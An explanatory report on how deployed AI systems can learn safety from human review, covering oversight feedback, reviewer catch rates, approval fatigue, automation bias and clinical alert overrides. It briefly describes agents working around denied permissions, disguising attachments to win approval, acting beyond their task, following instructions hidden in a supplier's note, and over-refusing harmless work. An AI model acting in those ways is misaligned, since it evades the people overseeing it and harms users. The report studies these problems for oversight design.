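# Human review as a source of learning about safety in deployed AI systems

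## What would it mean for a deployed AI system to learn safety from human review?

In human review, a person inspects an AI system's output or proposed action, before or after it takes effect. For example, a radiologist checks a program's reading of a scan, a bank clerk approves or refuses a refund that a chatbot has drafted, a developer stops a coding assistant from deleting a folder, or a safety driver takes the wheel of an automated car. These reviews leave records of approvals, rejections, edits, takeovers, ratings, complaints and overrides, where the reviewer does something other than what the system recommended. The term oversight feedback covers all of these records.

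Review matters more now that companies deploy AI agents. An agent is a system that lets a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that testing before release cannot replace review because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure beforehand. Someone has to judge actions as they come up. Whether those judgements make the system safer afterwards depends on what happens to the feedback.

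### Brake and teacher

A deployed AI system learns from human review when the review changes what the system does later, in cases the reviewer has not seen. Stopping or reversing one bad action does not by itself show that the system has learned.

Definitions of oversight mostly focus on intervention. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. According to the report, the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to step in during use, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. A system can satisfy that requirement without learning from the intervention, so it may propose the same thing again.

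One working group at the seminar, on software that matches applicants to jobs, went further and listed interventions ranging from alerting a decision maker and redoing a task to retraining the model or redesigning the system. The group had good reason to include retraining and redesign, because long-term discrimination appears across thousands of matches, and a reviewer who looks at one match at a time may never see it.

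A system may have review that stops its errors but no review that it learns from, or the reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. Each correction may have fully stopped the mistake it addressed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested the opposite case with customer-service agents at a simulated bank. The agents received feedback only after a conversation had ended, when any wrong change to an account was already in the database. Nothing stopped the first error, but the agents did better on later attempts.

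Human feedback may also teach a system something other than safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, mentions a system called Hedwig that uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for further input. This changes how often someone intervenes, but it may leave the agent's own judgement about dangerous actions unchanged.

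### Why a rejection leaves the model unchanged

A language model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Training adjusts these weights, but they then stay fixed in ordinary use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job therefore does not change them. The article describes this as fortunate for now, since bad actors could otherwise easily talk a model into racism. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed models as "largely static".

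Many agents' weights stay frozen after deployment, largely because updating them is expensive. According to Tablan and colleagues, each update needs training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Memento-Skills* (2026) likewise attributes the prevalence of frozen agents to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

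"Fixed weights" does not quite mean that nothing changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of learning in use:

- Within a session, earlier turns stay in the text that the model takes into account, so a rejection can affect the next few steps. The effect ends with the session.
- An external store keeps information across sessions while the weights stay the same.
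- The weights themselves change in response to experience.

Products already use the session-level and storage-level mechanisms widely, while weight changes after deployment remain mainly a research subject, though that research is advancing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights. In the test he describes, the model repaired a broken version of itself, which is some way short of learning from a reviewer's objection.

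Most deployed AI systems learn nothing from a rejected action that carries over to later sessions unless a person or program records the rejection and feeds it back to the system.

### One case through the loop

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but sharing a client's insurance information is inappropriate without a clear need to know. To extend this example, suppose an agent working on a claim at an insurance broker drafts an email to a colleague in another team, with the client's policy and claim details attached.

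The software pauses for human review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how software handles such a review: it holds the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and resumes according to the reviewer's input. Here the reviewer notices that the colleague is not involved in this claim and rejects the email, so the client's details are not sent.

The next step is to record the review. A useful record would include the proposed email, its rejection, and what the reviewer could see, especially the colleague's role. Without the role, nobody could later reconstruct why the email was wrong.

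Interpreting the rejection is harder. The reviewer may want the assistant never to email insurance details, never to send them to this colleague, never to send them to anyone outside the claim, or to send the claim number without the attachment. The reviewer may also have misclicked or been too tired to read. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a program that interprets corrections in coding work. It decides whether a correction states a lasting requirement, then extracts the behaviour, its scope, its conditions and its exceptions. If the meaning or scope stays unclear, the program does not turn the feedback into an active rule. That caution seems right, given the results from Janus, an earlier assistant that turned single permission decisions into broader rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that in Janus's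 trial with simulated users, a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one.

The system then stores the interpreted lesson. Tablan and colleagues use a WHEN–THEN form, so the lesson here might read "WHEN a message would carry a client's insurance details to a colleague, THEN check that the colleague is assigned to that client." *SafeCoEvo* (2026) sets out a format for lessons about actions beyond a user's authorisation. In that format, a lesson should also include exemptions for harmless cases and enough context to prevent over-refusal, the blocking of acceptable work. The rule above would therefore exempt messages that only arrange a meeting.

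A month later the agent is about to send another client's accident report to someone in marketing. The lesson helps only if the system finds it, matches it to the new case and acts on it, and agents often fail at the last step. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 19 coding tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agents followed preferences that users had expressed in earlier corrections. The agents met 31.6% of the checks with no rules available and 55.0% when given every rule in writing. The figure reached 70.1% when the rules carried explicit conditions and a checker tested the agent's work against them. In some of the failures, the agent had repeated the rule in its own plan and then broken it. These preferences were about tidying up, workflow and style, so the percentages do not carry over to privacy, but a broker would be unwise to assume that the agent will follow a lesson because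 it has been stored.

The agent's next actions produce more feedback. If the stored rule blocks a message to a claims handler who has just taken over the file, someone will complain, and the rule will need amending.

### Safety that nobody wrote down in advance

An organisation can give an agent some safety rules on the first day, which is simpler than having it learn them from review. But general rules do not settle every question of domain-specific safety, which concerns what counts as acceptable conduct in a particular field or organisation. For example, "Protect client data" does not determine whether a particular colleague may have a particular attachment. Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to local organisational rules, shifting user expectations and risk tolerances that vary by task, all of which are hard to list fully before deployment.

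Privacy norms depend on small details. In one group of cases from the experiments, a person shares that a friend attended a lecture. The acceptable cases tended to involve public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the unacceptable ones tended to involve fringe groups with radical beliefs. A single rule about "sharing someone's attendance at an event" would give the wrong result for one set of cases or the other.

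Professional protocols do exist in writing, often in great quantity, but the difficulty is applying them. The simulated bank that Tablan and colleagues used has roughly 700 interconnected policy documents. They cite published results in which leading models completed about 25% of the tasks in a single attempt. Even with the decisive documents placed directly in their instructions, the best models completed only about 40%. These figures measure completed tasks, and newer models may do better, but they are evidence that a system can have the rules without knowing what they require for a particular customer.

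Organisations differ in how much risk they tolerate, even when the facts are the same. Wrongly allowing a message may leak a secret, and wrongly blocking it may delay someone's treatment. An emergency department might let any clinician on shift see a record that a psychiatric clinic would restrict to two people, and neither policy is a mistake that a better general rule would correct.

Standards also change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists changing requirements and unexpected events among the reasons for keeping people involved, along with users' context, preferences and expertise. Reviewers can often recognise a breach of a rule they could not have written beforehand, and this is the main reason to hope that their reviews contain useful lessons.

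### Where a lesson can be kept

There are four places to put such a lesson, and a system may use several together.

- External memory is a store of written lessons that a model with fixed weights can search while it works. The WHEN–THEN sentence about insurance details would go here.
- A guardrail is a separate filter that allows or refuses a system's inputs, outputs or actions. The agent may go on drafting the bad email, and the filter stops it; some guardrails can adapt to users' complaints.
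- Model weights hold a lesson after further training. The model can then apply it without looking anything up.
- Rules and settings are whatever people rewrite by hand: the agent's standing instructions, say, or its permission to send attachments outside a case team.

The choice between storing a lesson in the model's weights and storing it outside them matters most when the lesson is wrong. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that the memory, skills and protocols around a model are explicit and editable. If the reviewer misjudged the insurance email, an administrator can find the sentence that records the lesson and delete it. A lesson in the weights can't be located this way. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the scope of such a lesson is difficult to pin down and that tracing, expiry and deletion all become much harder. However, a lesson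 in the weights may generalise beyond the incident that produced it, and it can't be missed because a search failed.

One common way of putting human judgements into weights is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward signal), and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores people would give. Its training data are often comparisons: here are two replies, which is better? In a standard version, the reward model gives reply A a score r(A) and reply B a score r(B), and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

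1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An output that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training fits the scores to the choices people made, and the reward model can then grade outputs that no person has read. According to Transformer, developers often do this in large batches before deployment.

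The weakness is that the score reflects whatever leads reviewers to approve an email, including things unrelated to safety. If reviewers at the broker tend to approve emails with official-sounding subject lines, the reward model will learn that preference along with their concern for clients, and training will push the agent towards both.

### What counts as understanding

A system understands a safety lesson, in a sense that can be tested, to the extent that it makes the right decisions on new cases, including boundary cases, and continues to do so when no reviewer is watching. A boundary case closely resembles another case but calls for the opposite decision. This definition describes only the system's conduct and leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside it.

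At the broker, a new case might be a different client's medical invoice, sent by chat instead of email. A boundary case would be sending the original attachment to the colleague who has just taken over the claim. An agent that blocks both looks careful in the first case but fails the second, because it has learned to refuse, which is easier than learning what is safe to send.

A system that repeats stored answers can seem to understand if it is tested on the same cases again. Tablan and colleagues address this objection, because their agents met each of 97 tasks four times. They reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, that the agents stored rules about situations, and that a second model also improved by reading rules the first had written. This makes rote replay unlikely, but it does not show much about new cases, since the second model worked on the same 97 tasks.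 They acknowledge that they did not measure generalisation to unseen task types. Kim and colleagues tested performance on new cases more directly, using cases they had kept out of the feedback from which the system learned. Where several cases derived from one scenario, they put all of them on the same side of the split, so that the system could not learn the answer from a near-copy. Their deployment was a simulation built from benchmarks, without the delayed or systematically skewed reports that a live one might bring.

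Winning approval can also be mistaken for learning safety. A system trained or adjusted to collect approvals can get them by acting well or by presenting its actions in a way that reviewers like. The latter is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. If an agent labels the insurance attachment "case notes", its approval rate may rise while the leaks continue, and someone reading only the approval log could not tell this from real improvement.

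To count as having learned safety, a system must also behave safely when no reviewer is present. Zhou and colleagues' experiment partly meets this condition. After the learning phase, they froze what the system had learned and gave it new tasks without further corrections from users, but an automatic checker could still reject an action or demand a revision. Good behaviour under those conditions counts in favour of the agent and checker as a combined system. If the checker could fail or an administrator could switch it off, the agent also needs to be tested alone. A direct test would compare the agent's decisions in matched cases with the approval step on and off, with no other cues to tell the cases apart. Any difference would measure how much the agent's good behaviour depends on a reviewer being present.

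## What does an approval or a rejection tell the system?

When the reviewer at the insurance broker rejected the agent's email, the rejection added to the record only that someone had objected to that message on that occasion. Other responses would have added more information or less.

| Reviewer's response | What the record then contains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the email go without looking | At most, a log entry | Whether anyone would have objected |
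| Approves it | One person did not object | Whether that person read it |
| Rejects it | One person objected | Why, and what would have been acceptable |
| Removes the attachment and sends the rest | An acceptable version | Which part of the change mattered |
| Rejects it and notes that the colleague is not on this claim | The objection and its ground | How far the reason reaches |

An approval or a bare rejection is much like an outcome verdict, which is feedback only on whether finished work was right or wrong. An edit is a correction, because it also shows what the right action would have been.

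A rejection is especially hard to interpret when the agent can look for another way to do the task. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by other means. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit. The study distinguishes refusing access to a password file from ruling out any approach that needs the password, but a click on "deny" doesn't show which the person meant.

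Approvals are the most common response and the least informative. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

Information theory puts a ceiling on what such answers can reveal. If people say no with probability p, each answer carries on average

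H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. For permission prompts this comes to about 0.19 bits, and for plans to about 0.96. Some of that information concerns taste or code quality, so the share that bears on safety is smaller still.

### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

Careful reviewers could have a 97% approval rate. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and Anthropic thinks most prompts concern routine commands. To tell habit from judgement, someone has to show reviewers actions already known to be dangerous and measure the catch rate, which is the share of those actions they stop.

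Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

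The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Working developers may not do this badly. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, and a model graded them, but they show that harmful actions got through manual approval outside the laboratory.

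### What one click is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a click should move an estimate of danger:

P(dangerous | approved) = P(approved | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(approved)

Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are dangerous, and that reviewers stop 13.6% of those and also reject 2% of safe actions. The 1% and 2% figures are assumptions. Out of 100,000 actions, 1,000 are dangerous, and reviewers approve 864 of them. They also approve 97,020 of the 99,000 safe ones. The probability that an approved action is dangerous is therefore 864 / 97,884, or about 0.88%, compared with 1% before review.

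A rejection changes the probability that an action is dangerous more than an approval does. Reviewers reject 136 dangerous actions and 1,980 safe ones, so about 6.4% of rejected actions (136 / 2,116) are dangerous. That is more than six times the starting figure, but about 94 of every 100 rejections are still of safe actions.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Chance of danger after approval | Chance of danger after rejection |
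|---|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.97% | 2.5% |
| 13.6% (average in the test) | 0.88% | 6.4% |
| 90% (a hypothetical careful reviewer) | 0.10% | 31% |

If the catch rate fell to 2%, the same as the assumed rate for safe actions, neither click would carry any information about danger.

Some systems already learn from approvals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes the coding agent mentioned earlier, which trains a small statistical model on a developer's past decisions to judge when to ask again. For example, five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. In the evaluation, the agent took an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users as a group, with an approval rate of 97%, would pass that threshold.

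A person's approval history is a reasonable guide to how often they want to be interrupted. But Shukla and colleagues also describe it as evidence that similar actions were safe, and approvals are much weaker evidence of that. At a 13.6% catch rate, even five fully independent approvals would only reduce a 1% risk to about 0.5%. Hedwig has other protections, including fixed limits that developers set and a score that accounts for security sensitivity and failed tests. A system that lacked these protections and treated approvals as proof of safety would mostly learn which actions people approve out of habit.

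### Tired reviewers and deferential ones

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the most direct measurement of it in this report. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed developers and found that about a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. It recommends against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference when designing these systems, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

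Reviewing code carefully or knowing about agents' security problems doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports and correlations, but they suggest that a warning email to staff is unlikely to fix the problem.

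Other approvals are uninformative because the prompt left out information the reviewer needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. Even a fresh, conscientious reviewer could approve a request to run "python3 setup.py" because it looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

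Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. It can affect a reviewer's first decision of the day as easily as the fiftieth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces it to aviation and other monitoring work that long predates current AI, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted each figure, but had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. People with favourable views of AI let more wrong figures stand. Sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

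In other experiments, people err in the opposite direction. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept a program's suggestion when it contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the program was right. Automation bias appeared in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it seemed to make it more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

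These results conflict less with the low catch rates than they first appear to. In both experiments, people formed a judgement before they saw the machine's, whereas someone answering a permission prompt sees the proposed action first and has no earlier answer to defend. This difference may explain much of the contrast, though none of these studies tested it directly.

The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is a good reason to measure again before applying the 13.6% figure to a hospital or a bank.

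### What never enters the record

Even with attentive reviewers, the record would have gaps. A client's complaint about an email the broker's agent sent can reveal that approving it was a mistake. But if the reviewer blocks the email, nobody learns what would have happened, and the colleague might have needed the document. Because wrong rejections mostly go undiscovered, a system that learns from rejections may keep blocking harmless work.

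When an earlier decision determines which cases ever receive a known outcome, statisticians call it the problem of selective labels. This problem also affects approvals. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people could set standing rules before supervising a simulated assistant for a day. At one point the assistant read recent bank transactions, which the task did not require. Of the 23 people who saw a prompt about this, 15 (65%) approved. The other twelve saw no prompt because their rules already covered access to private data; ten had banned it and two had allowed it. In total, 17 of the 35 people (49%) let the action happen, although the approval log alone would suggest that a clear majority did.

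Actions that nobody reviews carry no label and often leave no usable trace. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do. Even a company that looks for dangerous actions finds few. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test that used just 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, all from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody later noticed could not be included. For the same reason, a catch rate calculated from ordinary logs will be too high, because the logs leave out the misses.

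Ratings and complaints are selected in another way, because people choose whether to give them. An employee has a reason to complain when the system blocks a message, but a client whose details leaked may never find out. The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, over half the participants joined without taking the earlier survey on attitudes to AI. They performed like the survey-takers who viewed AI more favorably, who were less accurate than the others. Similar doubts apply to the ratings that clinicians in Kenya gave an AI assistant by pressing a button.

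It is also unclear what it means when a user doesn't step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than newcomers do, but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption from someone who normally lets the agent run is probably better evidence of a problem than a routine "deny", but it still doesn't show whether the problem was danger or poor code.

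### Getting more from each review

One remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a fixed number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, a reviewer who was sent every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed decline and does not measure how people perform. Anthropic's testers were also much less reliable than the simulated reviewer from the start, so a lighter load would not have solved their problem.

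The contrast between rejected plans and rejected prompts suggests that people think more carefully about weightier questions. Users can compare a plan with their own intentions, which they often can't do with a single command. But reducing the number of prompts isn't always enough on its own. In the simulated day, people who reviewed every action saw 18 prompts and approved 40% of the actions outside the task. Those who had written rules in advance saw about 11 prompts and approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule, which postponed the decision without making it easier.

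The evidence for better context is stronger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless in isolation. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, but sending the file would break the user's instruction because its contents came from the raw invoice rows.

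Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them violations, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

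The facts on the fuller screens came from a separate recorder of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. This matters because an agent that has gone wrong may also describe its action wrongly. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the interval for that gain includes no effect.

If the starting risk is again 1%, applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives a risk of 0.60% after an approval on the plainest screen and 0.28% after an approval on the fullest. A rejection raises the risk to about 5% on either screen, because people given more context also rejected more legitimate requests. Reviewers in ordinary work, where violations are rare, might behave differently from these volunteers, for whom half the requests were violations.

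Requiring reviewers to explain their rejections can give the system more to learn from each one, but it can also lead them to reject less often. Beck and colleagues asked half their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants flagged fewer figures and left more errors uncorrected, but they also made fewer false objections, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Agreeing was easier because only objections required extra work. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of approvals as well might even out the work, but this has yet to be tested.

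### When weak signals add up

When reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, a single click is poor evidence, but a hundred clicks could be good evidence. Suppose 100 people independently judge the same action, with the same error rates as before. A dangerous action gets about 14 rejections on average and a safe one about two, so the counts rarely overlap. A majority vote would approve both actions. It is more useful to compare the number of rejections with the number a safe action normally gets, which the system can do only if it knows that normal number.

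Pooling people's decisions did help in the simulated day. The people who approved each action separately let through 40% of the actions outside the task, but a majority of them rejected six of the seven such actions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, likewise studied many users' permission decisions to find the factors behind them, and built those factors into an automated assistant. Such a system can learn to predict people's choices well, but more data of the same kind won't show whether those choices are safe.

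The calculation with 100 reviewers assumes that they make mistakes independently. If they all miss the same dangerous actions, the extra approvals add no information and the risk stays at 0.88%. The seventh action in the simulated day was an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of people who were asked to approve each action allowed it. They may have done so because the call is fairly harmless, but a larger panel would have allowed it too. Among the people who had set their own rules and then saw prompts, majorities approved five of the six actions that the first group had mostly rejected. The second group was partly self-selected, but the reversal shows how much a pooled verdict can depend on how the system asks for approval.

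Beck and colleagues show that people tend to miss the same conceptual errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of the task. If three people voted and their errors were independent, a majority would catch about 91% of the misspellings but only 23% of the conceptual errors. Adding voters would raise the first percentage and lower the second. Agreement between reviewers is no safeguard here, since people who have all seen the same wrong suggestion may agree because of it.

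Sometimes reviewers agree because they all see the same limited information. If the screen shows only the filename report.csv and the auditor's address, none of them can tell what the file contains, and adding more reviewers won't change that. A smaller group would give the system better evidence about what is safe to send if some reviewers could trace the file's contents and some distrusted the agent from the start.

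## When a professional overrides the system, what should it learn?

A professional's override usually leaves a fuller record than a click on "deny". When a doctor turns down a recommended drug, the patient's chart shows what the doctor did instead, but seldom why. The recommendation may have been wrong, or the patient's file may have lacked something the doctor knew. The clinic may have been short of time, or the doctor may have agreed with the advice but been unsure how to carry it out. These explanations call for different changes to the system, and in some cases for none.

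Medicine has long experience of this problem because prescribing software has warned clinicians about allergies, doses and drug combinations for decades. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The studies predate today's AI systems, so the rates may not apply to them, but overrides are still difficult to interpret.

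A high override rate could mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless, and there is evidence for both. Expert reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for medicines whose warnings doctors often dismissed, and only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. But an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues cite found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. If a system showed fewer alerts in response to every override, it would suppress useful warnings as well as useless ones.

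Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert helps less than one might hope. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts and left no reason for 37.7%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared override reasons with patients' charts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. In 121 otherwise acceptable overrides, the clinician chose "will monitor as recommended" from a menu, but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43. In another 80 cases, the clinician chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the notes contained a possible reason in 70. Some clinicians probably pick whichever reason dismisses the alert fastest, while others have a good reason and don't type it.

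### Five types of override

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a clinical AI system to learn from overrides without treating them all alike. In its main example, a primary care clinician sees a recommendation to start a 67-year-old with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug first developed for diabetes. The evidence for these drugs is strong. *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure* (Merdas, Abed and colleagues, 2026) cites a large trial in which one of them reduced a combined measure of cardiovascular death and worsening heart failure by 26%. The clinician still declines the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist.

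The framework sorts overrides by the source of the disagreement:

| Type | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the clinician about not taking their medication, and the chart doesn't mention it | The patient information it takes into account |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor has the same facts and thinks the drug is wrong for this patient | Its estimate of how good the recommendation is |
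| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its information about the organisation's rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient to avoid a risk | Its estimate of what this clinician can do unaided, and perhaps the help it offers |

Only a judgement override is direct evidence against the recommendation. Acceptances can also mislead. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought.

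Capability overrides are plausible for this drug. In *Barriers to SGLT2 inhibitor prescribing in primary care*, Dattani, Purssell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 primary care staff in England, mainly about kidney disease. About three quarters supported using the drugs in the main groups of patients, but only 48% felt comfortable starting them. The most common barriers were lack of experience (38.5%), uncertainty about when to use the drugs and how to monitor patients (26.6%), and lack of time for counselling (18.3%).

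The Jordanian study by Merdas and colleagues shows how easily a system could get the type wrong. Of the treating physicians surveyed, 44.4% waited for a cardiologist before starting the drug, and only 34.7% felt confident starting it without one. The physicians also reported that insurers approved 71.4% of cardiologists' prescriptions but 29.6% of those from general and family doctors. For many of these patients, a referral may have been the surest way to get the drug paid for. A system that saw only the referral might record a capability problem when the real obstacle was an insurer's rule.

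### Giving skilled reviewers more weight

Singh and colleagues build on the comparison formula that developers use to train reward models, and add a term for the reviewer's skill:

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)])

- r is the system's recommendation, and a′ is what the clinician did instead.
- P is the probability that the clinician prefers a′ to r.
- R is the reward model's score for an action. In the full version it also depends on the patient's condition, s, and on the organisation and its payment contract, c.
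- κ (kappa) is the clinician's estimated capability in one area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can change over time.
- β (beta) sets how closely the clinician's choices should follow the scores. It rises with capability: β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive constants.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), as in the standard formula.

If β is close to zero, the clinician's choice is close to a coin toss whatever the scores are. If β is large, the clinician nearly always chooses the higher-scoring action.

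For illustration, suppose β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2. An experienced doctor with κ = 0.9 then has a β of 2.3, and a nurse practitioner who is new to the drug, with κ = 0.2, has a β of 0.9. Suppose also that one of the two actions, drug or referral, is better by one point, but the system hasn't identified which.

| | Experienced doctor | New nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an override if the referral is better | 91% | 71% |
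| Chance of an override if the drug is better | 9% | 29% |

If the system starts from even odds, the doctor's override raises the probability that the referral is better to 91%, and the nurse practitioner's raises it to 71%. The nurse practitioner's override has less effect because a less experienced clinician is more likely to override good advice. It still has some effect because β₀ keeps β above zero even for someone whose estimated capability is zero.

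### How a sound recommendation disappears

Now suppose that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start the drug because they are unsure of their skill. A naive learner gives everyone the same β, counts 35 against 15, scores the referral above the drug and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, in which the system drops correct but difficult recommendations because most of its users lack the skill to carry them out. The system should have kept the recommendation and helped clinicians follow it, for instance by showing the patient's kidney function and potassium, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

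The error is also hard to detect, because clinicians can't accept or reject a suggestion they no longer see. The override rate falls, which looks like an improvement.

Weighting by skill can prevent this, but the margin may be small. If the clinicians decide independently and the two actions differ by one point, the evidence on each side is the sum of its clinicians' β values. With the invented numbers, the 35 who decline contribute 35 × 0.9 = 31.5 and the 15 who accept contribute 15 × 2.3 = 34.5, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the drug. If the system had estimated the capability of those 15 at 0.7 instead of 0.9, their total would be 28.5, and the odds would be about 20 to 1 against the drug.

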